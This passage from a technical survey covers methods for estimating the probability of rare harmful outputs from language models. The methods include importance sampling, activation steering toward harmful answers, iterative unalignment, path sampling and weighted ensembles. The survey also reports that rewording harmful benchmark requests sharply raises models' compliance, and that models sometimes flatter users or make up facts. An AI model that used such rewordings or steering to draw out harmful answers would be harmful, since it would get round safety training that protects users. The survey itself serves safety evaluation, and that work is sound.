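The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Because several methods often returned zero, each method's estimates were first adjusted with a fitted formula, ax^c + b, whose constants were chosen to minimise the loss against the reference values of the other targets. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The first column shows the loss from always giving the same best-fitting number, which is about as well as plain Monte Carlo can do with this budget.

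| Model | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

The importance samplers did best on average, and GLD was barely better than a constant estimate. MHIS did better than ITGIS on the larger models, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. Results varied a lot between input distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for prompts made of short worked patterns, but 2.19 for Spanish words, where both ITGIS and QLD had lower losses.

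None of these estimates was precise. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if every estimate were nearly four times too low or about 11 times too high, and this loss was measured after the estimates had been corrected using the true answers.

### Does an estimate require finding a failure?

Wu and Hilton argue that importance sampling is at least as hard as searching for a prompt that triggers the failure. The estimate is a weighted count of failures among the sampled prompts, so it is zero unless at least one of them triggers the failure. Getting a positive estimate therefore requires finding such a prompt, and importance sampling returns zero when no feasible search can find one. The same is true of multilevel splitting if it runs on the prompts themselves.

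One example is a model that outputs a scrambled 256-bit string, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate. Treating the output as random gives 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

The hash example shows that estimating a probability can be easier than finding an input, but the estimate is right only on average over all hashes. If the inputs are also 256 bits long and the function behaves like a random one, about 37% of hashes have no input that produces them. Their true probability is zero, but the method would still give 2⁻²⁵⁶. Giving every hash the same estimate is reasonable when nothing is known about a particular one. In a trained model, however, training may have produced a specific connection between some unusual prompt and a harmful output, and an estimate that assumes randomness or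 independence would leave that connection out.

QLD had this problem in practice. Its loss improved with far more than 65,536 samples, but levelled off while still worse than the importance samplers' loss. More samples would have removed the error from an uneven split between the two parts, so Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

They are still more interested in extrapolation, partly because developers could use the estimate in training. If the estimate is a differentiable function of the model's weights, training can reduce it directly. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding prompts that trigger the failure and training on them, which developers already do and call adversarial training. Extrapolation might reduce failures that no search has found, provided that the estimate depends on the real failures and not just on the assumptions behind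 it.

### Splitting inside the model

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) uses the same benchmark. It still works with activations but replaces the recombination step with multilevel splitting. Splitting is harder to apply to text because a prompt can only change by whole tokens, whereas an activation can change by any small amount.

GA-AMLS fits a distribution to 65,536 whitened activations. It starts with 2,000 of them, keeps the 40% whose target logit is closest to being the highest, and copies those until there are 2,000 again. Each copy takes 900 random steps before the next selection. The steps favour activations that are more probable under the fitted distribution. A target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds of this process.

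Under ideal conditions, splitting gives an unbiased estimate of the target's probability under the fitted distribution. That probability may differ from the one under real prompts, depending on how well the distribution fits, especially in the tails. Parulekar and Liu use Student-t distributions, which look like bell curves with heavier tails. With their usual setting of five degrees of freedom, a single coordinate exceeds 6 about once in 1,100 draws, compared with once in a billion under a standard bell curve.

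They tested the effect of this choice on 12 targets for hexadecimal prompts in the two-layer model. With a bell curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. The number fell to six with ten degrees of freedom, one with five and none with three. The estimates for English words and one type of Python code hardly changed. Twelve targets is a small sample, but a tester without reference values could not have known which tail was right.

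The fitted distribution also treats the 512 coordinates as independent, so GA-AMLS still relies on the assumption that limited QLD. Replacing this distribution with one whose coordinates become extreme together removed the one remaining severe underestimate. Some of the activations that the method counts may also not correspond to any prompt.

Repeating the estimate doesn't reveal these errors. Over five runs per target, random variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from differences between targets, which repetition doesn't change.

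### Why the ranking flips

Parulekar and Liu object to the 2024 scoring because its correction needs the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. They propose the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which is finite for an estimate of zero. For a true probability p and an estimate u, and with each rarity counting equally, it is

loss = p^(α−2) · ∫ₚᵘ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt

The integral adds up penalties for every value t between the truth and the estimate. A larger α makes the penalties grow faster as t approaches zero, so α controls how much more heavily the rule penalizes underestimates than overestimates. The small number ε keeps the penalties finite at zero. The factor in front of the integral makes the loss from a tenfold error about the same whether p is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. For any α, the rule is proper, meaning that someone who is unsure of p minimizes their expected loss by reporting their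 honest estimate.

With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5, being too high and being too low by the same factor cost the same. Ignoring ε, the penalties are:

| Error | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

QLD tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest targets. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from target to target, and some of its estimates are far too low. With α = 2, an estimate that is a thousand times too low costs as much as about 170 that are a thousand times too high, so a few severe underestimates decide the result. The average losses were:

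| Model and penalty | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer, α = 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers, α = 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers, α = 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on the use, and that QLD suits audits where missing a catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm. But QLD's advantage there comes from its bias toward overestimating on this benchmark, and the method doesn't guarantee an overestimate. A tester who wants a margin of safety could instead multiply a less biased estimate by a chosen factor.

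The importance samplers fell from first place in 2024 to last, mainly because they often return zero for the rarest targets and these zeros are no longer corrected. With the ε used for α = 1.5, a zero estimate gives a loss of about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹, and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵. The samplers' losses fall steeply as ε grows, while the order of QLD and GA-AMLS hardly changes. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had made QLD look worse in 2024.

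Even the best scores correspond to large errors. With α = 1.5, a method would get a loss of 17 if every estimate were off by a factor of about 110, and QLD's loss of 67 corresponds to a factor of about 1,300. The reference values are also noisy. A target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently with α = 1.5. GA-AMLS's lead is clearest for targets rarer than about one in two million. For more common targets, QLD did better on the two-layer and four-layer models.

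The methods also didn't have equal computing time. GA-AMLS took 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD, and three to seven times as long as the importance samplers. By Parulekar and Liu's counts of arithmetic operations for the two-layer model, using GA-AMLS on 256 targets takes roughly half as many operations as running all 4.3 billion plain prompts, which give estimates for every token at once. GA-AMLS should compare better on large models, because it repeats only the model's final step, which takes little compute. So far there are no results for models with more than four layers, for realistic prompts, or for failures of more than one token.

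### Analysing the network instead of sampling

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that has since concentrated on a more basic question: whether an analysis of a network's structure can estimate its average output better than random sampling. In November 2025, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, illustrated the aim with a program that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. They put the cost of this estimate at about three million samples, compared with 10¹⁸ for plain Monte Carlo. (A relative error of 10% would take at least a hundred times as many in both cases.)

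This estimate depends on showing that the conditions are independent. If one in a thousand of the inputs that meet the first condition also meets the other two, the true probability is 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than the estimate. QLD assumes independence, whereas Neyman and colleagues want to work out from the network's weights whether the conditions are independent and, if not, how they are related.

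Their central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has a short explanation of its structure, and that an algorithm given this explanation can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can in the same amount of time. The explanation needn't make sense to a person and could be as large as the network. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", meaning it deduces the answer from the structure rather than generalising from examples, though they have no formal definition of the term.

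The Alignment Research Center's *ARC progress update*, the forum version of the same post, explains why the center aims only to match sampling in general. If a network's average output depends on 1,024 effectively random calculations and there is time to run only half of them, the best an algorithm can do is run those 512 and guess the rest, because there is no structure left to exploit. This is only slightly better than sampling. The center expects a much larger advantage for trained networks, which have more structure. Because an explanation is useful only if it can be found, a second version of the conjecture has another algorithm build the explanation during training. Even if this took as long as the training itself, the center would consider the time well worth spending to avoid a catastrophe.

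But matching random sampling is a weak standard for rare events. As *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out, always guessing zero has a tiny squared error. If the failure probability p is 10⁻⁹, that error is 10⁻¹⁸, while a million random samples have an expected squared error of 10⁻¹⁵. Guessing zero has a lower expected error than sampling until there are more than 1/p samples, so an algorithm could satisfy the principle and still fail to give a useful estimate of a one-in-a-billion failure probability.

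The most developed result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate weighted sums with a fixed nonlinear function, with random weights and standard normal inputs. A single unit shows why sampling may be unnecessary. If a unit outputs the larger of its input and zero, and its input is a standard normal variable, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 1.5%.

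For a whole network, the algorithm passes a summary of the distribution from layer to layer. The summary includes the averages and correlations of the units. More accurate versions add higher-order terms, called cumulants, that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. In wide networks these departures are small because each unit adds up many small contributions, so a few terms approximate the distribution well.

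Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with polynomial nonlinear functions and a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width when the target error is small enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and the more usual function above, the algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the events became rarer. Because the estimates are differentiable, the researchers could also use them to train a network in a simple setting.

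The method becomes less accurate as layers are added, and it needs an input distribution with a known formula, which nobody has for the prompts that people type. The larger gap is between random weights and trained ones, because training creates the kind of structure that the algorithm would need an explanation for. In its November 2025 update, the Alignment Research Center reported substantial progress, but not yet a finished algorithm, for two-layer networks in which only the second layer had been trained.

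## How are rare outputs of language models estimated?

Wu and Hilton left out the randomness in a model's choice of words. A tester can measure the failures this randomness causes by fixing the prompt and estimating how likely the model is to give a harmful answer.

For a language model, a test case x is a whole answer to a given prompt, and the nominal distribution P0 is the model's distribution over answers to that prompt. Testers of driving systems have to estimate P0 from traffic data, but testers of a language model know it exactly, because the model gives a probability for every token it might write next. Deciding which answers count as failures is harder. People can't read millions of answers, so researchers usually leave this decision to a second language model, called a judge.

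### One answer or ten thousand

Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. They took 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, without any tricks for getting round safety training, and gave them to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. For each request, each model gave one "greedy" answer, in which it always writes the most probable token, and then 10,000 random answers. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

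| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests rose from five to about 230. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples per request it answered more.

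Some of the increase may come from the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never got a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of being counted. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and strictly speaking, their estimates measure how often the judge flags an answer.

These counts required about three million answers per model, yet a harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000 had a 37% chance of not appearing. Estimating the probabilities of rarer answers calls for importance sampling.

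### The weight of an answer

As mentioned earlier, the importance weight of an answer is a product of one ratio per token. Each ratio compares the token's probabilities given the tokens before it:

w(x) = [p0(x₁)/q(x₁)] · [p0(x₂ given x₁)/q(x₂ given x₁)] · … · [p0(x_L given x₁ … x_L₋₁)/q(x_L given x₁ … x_L₋₁)]

Suppose the original model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.2, and the proposal gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The ratios are 1, 0.05 and 0.5, so the answer's weight is their product, 0.025.

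Each token that the model writes contributes a ratio to the weight, but prompt tokens do not. If the model reasons before it answers, every reasoning token counts, even if the judge reads only the final answer. For conversations, Angell and colleagues suggest using a simulated user. The simulator's probabilities are the same under both distributions, so they cancel out of the weight.

The ideal proposal also has a token-by-token form. Let g be the probability that an answer with a given opening will end up as a failure. Before the first token, g is the failure probability p. The ideal proposal multiplies the probability of each possible next token by

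g(opening with that token)/g(opening without it)

For example, if a token raises the chance of failure from one in a million to one in a thousand, it is sampled a thousand times as often under the ideal proposal as under the original model. The token's ratio in the weight is the inverse, 1/1000. When these ratios are multiplied along a failing answer, all the intermediate values of g cancel, leaving p divided by 1, so every failure has weight p under the ideal proposal.

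But calculating g requires summing over every possible continuation. Yang and colleagues put the number of ten-token sequences at about 10⁴⁷ for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Practical methods have to estimate which openings lead to failure with less computation.

### Steering the model's activations

Angell and colleagues use an unsafe version of the model as their proposal. They use activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers as it generates an answer. A stronger shift produces more harmful answers, but the answers become less like those the original model would give, so the weights become more uneven.

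Two other settings keep the proposal closer to the original model. One mixes the probabilities of the steered and original models at every token. The other switches to the original model after a set number of tokens, so every later ratio is exactly 1. Switching loses little of the benefit of steering if the start of an answer largely determines whether the rest is harmful.

Mixing at every token limits weights much less tightly than the defensive mixture described earlier, which chooses one distribution for the whole test case. If the original model has a 10% share, a defensive mixture limits the weight of an answer to 10. Mixing at every token limits each token's ratio to 10, so the limit for a 50-token answer is 10⁵⁰.

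Angell and colleagues choose the settings with the cross-entropy method. They draw answers under many random combinations of settings, weight the harmful ones, and pick the combination that makes those answers most probable. They tune the settings on a tenth of the requests, then use the same proposal for every request. On every model they tested, the tuned proposal had a lower squared error than proposals with other steering strengths.

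Importance sampling estimates from 1,000 answers per request generally agreed with plain sampling estimates from 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough for probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. They also estimated how often two models flattered the user or made up facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

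The agreement is good evidence for the method at probabilities of one in a thousand or more. It is weaker evidence at one in 10,000, where the reference value comes from a single harmful answer in 10,000 runs and has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 560 in a million. The comparison also excludes requests with no harmful answers in 10,000 runs, which for Olmo-3-7B would be about four in five. If the method were badly wrong on those requests, the comparison wouldn't show it.

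Some reported estimates are far smaller. The estimate for one request to Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², and at that rate plain sampling would take about 200 billion attempts on average to produce one such answer. An estimate this small could mean that the model is very safe or that the proposal misses the most likely ways of failing. For the estimate to be correct, the judge would also have to wrongly flag fewer than five in a trillion of Phi-4's ordinary answers, and 10,000 answers are too few to establish that. It is safer to read the estimate as "too rare for this test to measure".

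### Training a proposal

Steering moves the activations in a fixed direction. Yang and colleagues change the model's weights instead, training a separate proposal for each event. A change in the weights alters the next-token probabilities after every possible opening, so the proposal can respond differently to different openings. They call the method iterative unalignment. In their main experiments it works as follows:

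1. Draw 128 answers from the current proposal.
2. Calculate a surrogate score for each answer, which measures how strongly the proposal favours the event at each step. If the event is that a particular word appears, the score is the average logarithm of that word's probability.
3. Calculate a penalty for how far the proposal's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, added up over the whole answer.
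4. Use gradients to change the weights so as to increase the surrogate score minus λ times the penalty, where λ is an adjustable number.
5. Increase λ if the importance weights in the batch are too uneven, and reduce it if they are more even than necessary.

After 300 rounds, they stop training, draw new answers from the final proposal, and use them to calculate the usual importance-sampling estimate. The earlier formula has two causes of error, event scarcity and weight dispersion. The surrogate mainly addresses the first, and the penalty mainly addresses the second.

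The surrogate provides a training signal before any failure has occurred. A word with a probability of 10⁻⁹ won't appear in the first batch, but its probability at every step is known, and training can raise it. The penalty also provides a signal because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, including the tens of thousands that the proposal didn't sample.

When a fixed λ was too small, the proposal concentrated on a few answers and the estimates were far too low. When it was too large, the event stayed rare under the proposal. Applying the penalty only to answers that contained the event also made the results worse, because early batches contained no such answers and so training began without any penalty.

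### Why training on known failures can backfire

Another approach, which may seem simpler, is to collect some failures and train the proposal to repeat them. Suppose a model can fail by giving any of 1,000 answers, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹, so p is one in a million. The tester has found five of these answers and trains the proposal until it gives each one 10% of the time.

Half of all draws are now failures, and each has a weight of 10⁻⁹/0.1, or 10⁻⁸. The estimate is 0.5 × 10⁻⁸, or five in a billion, which is 200 times too low because it includes only the five known answers. The weights are all equal, so the effective sample size looks perfect. Training has also taken probability away from other answers. If it has halved the probability of each of the 995 unknown failures, one of them turns up about once in two million draws, with a weight of 2. In a batch of 1,000 draws, that answer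 would raise the estimate to about 0.002, which is 2,000 times p.

Yang and colleagues saw both this problem and its opposite when they trained the proposal on the highest-scoring answers in each batch. Without importance weights, the proposal concentrated on the answers it had seen, and the estimates were far too low. When they used the weights, as in the cross-entropy method for estimation, the proposal barely changed. An event with a probability of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ became only 1.6 times as common, and two rarer events each appeared once in 64,000 draws.

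Searches for varied failures have the same limit. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty describe a way to find diverse harmful answers to a fixed prompt with less computation than random sampling. But the diversity of those answers doesn't show how much of the total probability of a harmful answer they account for.

A surrogate can avoid the problem if it favours every important route to the failure, which Yang and colleagues call high recall. Favouring some harmless answers as well matters less, because these score zero and only waste draws. Suppose the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data. The surrogate could be the probability of issuing the delete command. Every failure requires this command, although some draws would include it without the extra permissions.

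A preliminary test used a proposal trained to write one particular word to estimate the probabilities of related events. The error was smallest for the event that the word appears. It was larger when the event also required other words, or when other words could take its place. A surrogate for a necessary step can therefore help, but the estimate gets worse as the surrogate matches the failure less closely.

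### Events with known probabilities

Checking an estimate of 10⁻⁹ by counting failures would take far too long, so Yang and colleagues chose events with a simpler structure. In most of their 319 events, a chosen token appears at least once in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens of a story.

The reference value for a token was computed by sampling ordinary answers from the original model and adding up the token's probability at each step of an answer, stopping if the token appeared. If that probability is 10⁻¹⁰ at each of ten steps, the total is 10⁻⁹, even if the token never appears. The average of these totals is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the token appears in an answer. One set of about a million answers gave reference values for every token in the vocabulary. For the rarest event with the larger model, Gemma-2, the reference value was 1.08 × 10⁻⁹, with a relative error of 1.3%.

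For these events, the reference calculation estimates the probability better than importance sampling does, but most real failures have no such shortcut. The events can still test iterative unalignment because its estimates don't use the reference calculation and count only answers in which the token appears.

Yang and colleagues also needed a suitable measure of error. Relative mean-square error can mislead when a method usually underestimates and very rarely gives an enormous overestimate. The squared relative error is at most 1 for an underestimate, but 81 for an estimate ten times too high and 9,801 for one 100 times too high. A bad method therefore looks good if the enormous overestimates don't occur in the test. For one token with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, the estimates were scattered, mostly too low, and the worst in the set, yet this token showed the largest improvement over plain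 Monte Carlo by this measure.

They use quantile log error instead, which is the 95th percentile of

|log₁₀(estimate/p)|

over repeated estimates. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth, and an estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. By this standard, plain Monte Carlo reaches a value of 1 with about 3/p answers. That is the number from the rule of three, because the main risk is seeing no failures at all. The measure ignores the worst 5% of estimates, so it can't show how extreme they are.

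The table shows how many answers GPT-2 Small had to generate to reach a quantile log error of 1. The last column compares total computing time, including the time to train the proposal. Each of the first two rows is an average over ten events.

| Event | Probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Iterative unalignment | Gain in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, within 10 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 |
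| One token, within 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |
| Three tokens in a set order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Three common tokens in any order | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | 0.007 |

For one token within 50, this takes about 37 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 25 days. The average gain for single tokens in this range stayed above 800 at all three lengths and at every accuracy plotted. The strictest accuracy plotted was to within a factor of about three, so the figure of 800 doesn't apply to an accuracy of 10%.

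Training one of these single-token proposals takes as long as generating about 46,000 ordinary answers. For an estimate within a factor of ten, the method can therefore save time only if the event is rarer than about one in 15,000. The gain in computing time depends mostly on how slow plain Monte Carlo is, so the number of answers needed is a better measure of how hard an event is for the proposal. Three tokens in any order needed about 12 times as many answers as one token within the same length, even though the three-token event is roughly 100 times as common. The proposal has to cover six possible orders and can easily miss some of them.

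With only 128 answers after training, the average quantile log error was 1.17 (a factor of about 15) for the 60 single-token events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities below 10⁻⁷. Errors were generally larger on Gemma-2, which has about 20 times as many parameters and a vocabulary five times the size. Yang and colleagues also used the same objective to train simpler proposals that add one vector to the model's activations or final scores. These proposals lost more of their advantage as the accuracy requirement tightened.

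These events are much simpler than harmful behaviour. A token can appear almost anywhere, and its probability is an excellent surrogate. The rarest targets include fragments of web code such as "ThumbnailImage". The tested event closest to a safety failure is text that a simple word-counting classifier rates as profane. At the strictest cutoff, ten tokens from GPT-2 Small had a probability of about 9 in 100,000 of being rated profane. The trained proposal needed 64 answers to estimate this, instead of about 35,000.

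### Rewriting the end of an answer

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a method from computational chemistry to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read, and how often it writes completions of unusually high or low probability. The method leaves the model unchanged.

They apply exponential tilting to a score φ(x) for the whole answer, such as a standard readability index. With bias b, the tilted distribution is proportional to p0(x) · e^(bφ(x)). Nobody can draw from it directly, so they use a Markov chain called transition path sampling:

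1. Start with a complete answer and cut it at a random point.
2. Let the model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new answer if its score is higher. If its score is lower by an amount d, accept it with probability e^(−bd). Otherwise keep the old answer.

This simple rule applies when the answers have a fixed length and the new endings come from the original model. The model's probabilities then cancel, so the rule needs only the two scores.

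One value of b covers only part of the range of scores, so Dorman and colleagues run chains at several values and combine them using a method related to bridge sampling. This method estimates the unknown normalizing constants of all the tilted distributions together. Each answer's weight then depends only on its score, which avoids an unstable product over tokens. The remaining difficulty is getting the Markov chain to reach the rare answers. Cutting an answer near its end changes little, but cutting it near the beginning discards most of what made it unusual.

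Yang and colleagues tried path sampling on five of their single-token events. They used the token's average log-probability as the score and allowed it about 1.4 times the computing time of iterative unalignment.

| Reference probability | Iterative unalignment | Path sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
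| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the zeros to the method's local changes. They also warn that chains can pass the usual convergence check without finding a single event.

But the trial leaves open whether path sampling can reach rarer events. It used biases from 0.1 to 1 and didn't tune them for particular events. Even at the strongest bias, an answer gained ten times the weight only if it made the target ten times as probable on average. The first event became only 1.7 times as common in the samples, and the second about six times as common. With so little amplification, the expected number of instances of the third event in 128,000 answers was at most about one, so finding none is unsurprising. A stronger bias might have worked better, or it might have caused the chains to get stuck.

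### Copying promising openings

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also sample only from the original model. Their method, first used in physical simulations in the 1990s, is a relative of multilevel splitting. It works on unfinished answers:

1. Start N answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend all of them to a checkpoint, say 20 tokens.
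3. Sort the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure.
4. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill them by copying answers from that group at random, in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
5. Repeat until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of the failures.

Suppose a model is writing 100 answers, and after 20 tokens 95 look safe and five look risky. Each group is resampled to 50 copies. The risky group keeps its total weight of 0.05, so each of its copies weighs 0.001, and the safe group keeps its 0.95, so each of its copies weighs 0.019. Half of the remaining computation then goes to openings that make up 5% of the probability, and the weights correct for this oversampling.

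Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average no matter how the tester groups the answers, though a good grouping makes it more accurate. Their method requires no training and sorts the answers using either a score for the unfinished text or the model's internal activations, which can contain early signs of whether an answer will be safe.

Their formula for the variance shows how much this can help. Suppose that one opening in 1,000 is risky, that 1% of the continuations from a risky opening are harmful, and that all other answers are safe. The failure probability is 10⁻⁵, so plain Monte Carlo needs ten million answers for a relative error of 10%. With one checkpoint that separates risky openings perfectly, the squared relative error is about

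(999 + 198)/N

and N is about 120,000. The 999 comes from chance in how many answers reach a risky opening, and the 198 from chance in how those openings continue. Copying reduces only the second part, so most of the remaining error comes from the shortage of risky openings. Earlier checkpoints could help with that if the first few tokens already contained a useful signal. If the groups had nothing to do with failure, half the answers would go to an irrelevant one-thousandth of the probability, and the method would need about 20 million answers, twice as many as plain Monte Carlo.

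Copies can also come from too few originals. Yang and colleagues tested a related method that looks two tokens ahead and copies the most promising openings. Most of the copies came from a few openings, and the method's efficiency over ten events averaged 0.87 times that of plain Monte Carlo. The weighted ensemble keeps some places for every occupied group, so no single group can take them all, but all the copies within a group can still descend from one answer.

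Liu and colleagues point out the further advantage that the same samples give an unbiased estimate even if the tester later changes the definition of failure. But a proposal trained for one kind of failure may almost never produce another, and the reused samples can then give an inaccurate estimate.

### Access and evidence

The methods differ in how much access to the model they need and in how far anyone has checked their results.

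| Work | What the tester needs | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Access to activations and token probabilities, plus examples of harmful answers | Agreement with plain sampling on harmful requests, down to about 10⁻⁴ |
| Yang and colleagues | Access to the weights, plus a differentiable surrogate for the failure | Independent reference values down to 10⁻⁹ for single tokens and 10⁻⁶ for combinations |
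| Dorman and colleagues | The ability to continue a partial answer, plus a score for complete ones | Accurate to about 10⁻⁵ in a small outside trial, with no rarer events found |
| Liu and colleagues | The ability to continue a partial answer, plus a score or activations for sorting | Proof that the estimate is unbiased, and reported gains on safety tasks with small and large models |

An outside tester who can't see a model's weights or activations could in principle use path sampling or a weighted ensemble guided by a score. Both require the developer to let the tester supply the start of an answer. The methods that change the model are mainly for developers and for testers of open models.

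For a developer who can use any of these methods, iterative unalignment has the strongest evidence for very rare events, if a good surrogate exists. Finding one for deception or sabotage could be difficult, and a surrogate that misses one way of failing can make the estimate too low. Steering has better evidence on actual harmful answers, but only at probabilities almost high enough to estimate from 10,000 plain samples. Yang and colleagues describe constructing realistic, rare and verifiable events as a research topic of its own. Their longest test answers were 50 tokens. An agent that works for hours may write many thousands, and each token adds another ratio to the weight.

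## What if the assumed conditions of use are wrong?

Every estimate of p depends on the nominal distribution P0, which the tester has to assume. The developer of a language model can calculate the probability of any answer to a given prompt, but has to guess which prompts people will send. Testers also have to guess at traffic, weather and other outside conditions. More draws bring the estimate closer to the failure probability under P0, which may differ from the probability under real conditions.

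The probability of a rare failure is especially sensitive to errors in P0 because rare failures lie in its tail. Suppose a tester assumes that x is standard normal, but its true mean is 0.5 or its true standard deviation is 1.2. The table shows how many times higher the true failure probability is than the one the tester calculates.

| Real conditions | Failure means x ≥ 1 (assumed p: 16%) | Failure means x ≥ 4 (assumed p: 32 in a million) | Failure means x ≥ 6 (assumed p: one in a billion) |
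|---|---|---|---|
| Centre at 0.5 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 19 |
| Standard deviation of 1.2 | 1.3 | 14 | 290 |
| Both | 2.1 | 56 | 2,300 |

With a proposal centred at 4, about 450 draws are enough to estimate the failure rate under the assumed conditions, 32 in a million, to within 10%. If the real standard deviation is 1.2, the true rate is about 430 in a million, but a million draws would still give 32 in a million, with a much smaller margin of error.

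Records of past use help determine the centre and spread of P0, but they contain few rare conditions. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from a group whose requests make the system fail 10% of the time, while all other uses fail once in a million. The overall failure probability, p, is then 101 in a million. A record of 1,000 random uses has a 37% chance of including no uses from that group, and a tester who built P0 from a record that missed the group would underestimate p about a hundredfold.

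### Rewording a request

Angell and colleagues measured how much a language model's failure probability depends on wording. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the harmful StrongREJECT requests 25 times each. Grok-3 refused to rewrite the other four because of biological risks. The rewrites still ask for harmful things, but they contain no tricks for getting around safety training.

Importance sampling then gave an estimated probability of a harmful answer for each version, and rewording alone often changed it by several orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 when a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was reworded as a request for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". If users chose among the 25 rewrites at random, that wording alone would raise the average probability to at least 1.1%, about 86,000 times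 the estimate for the original.

This example uses the worst of 25 rewrites, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. But plain sampling also showed a large difference. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each original and 100 to its worst rewrite. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewrites. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

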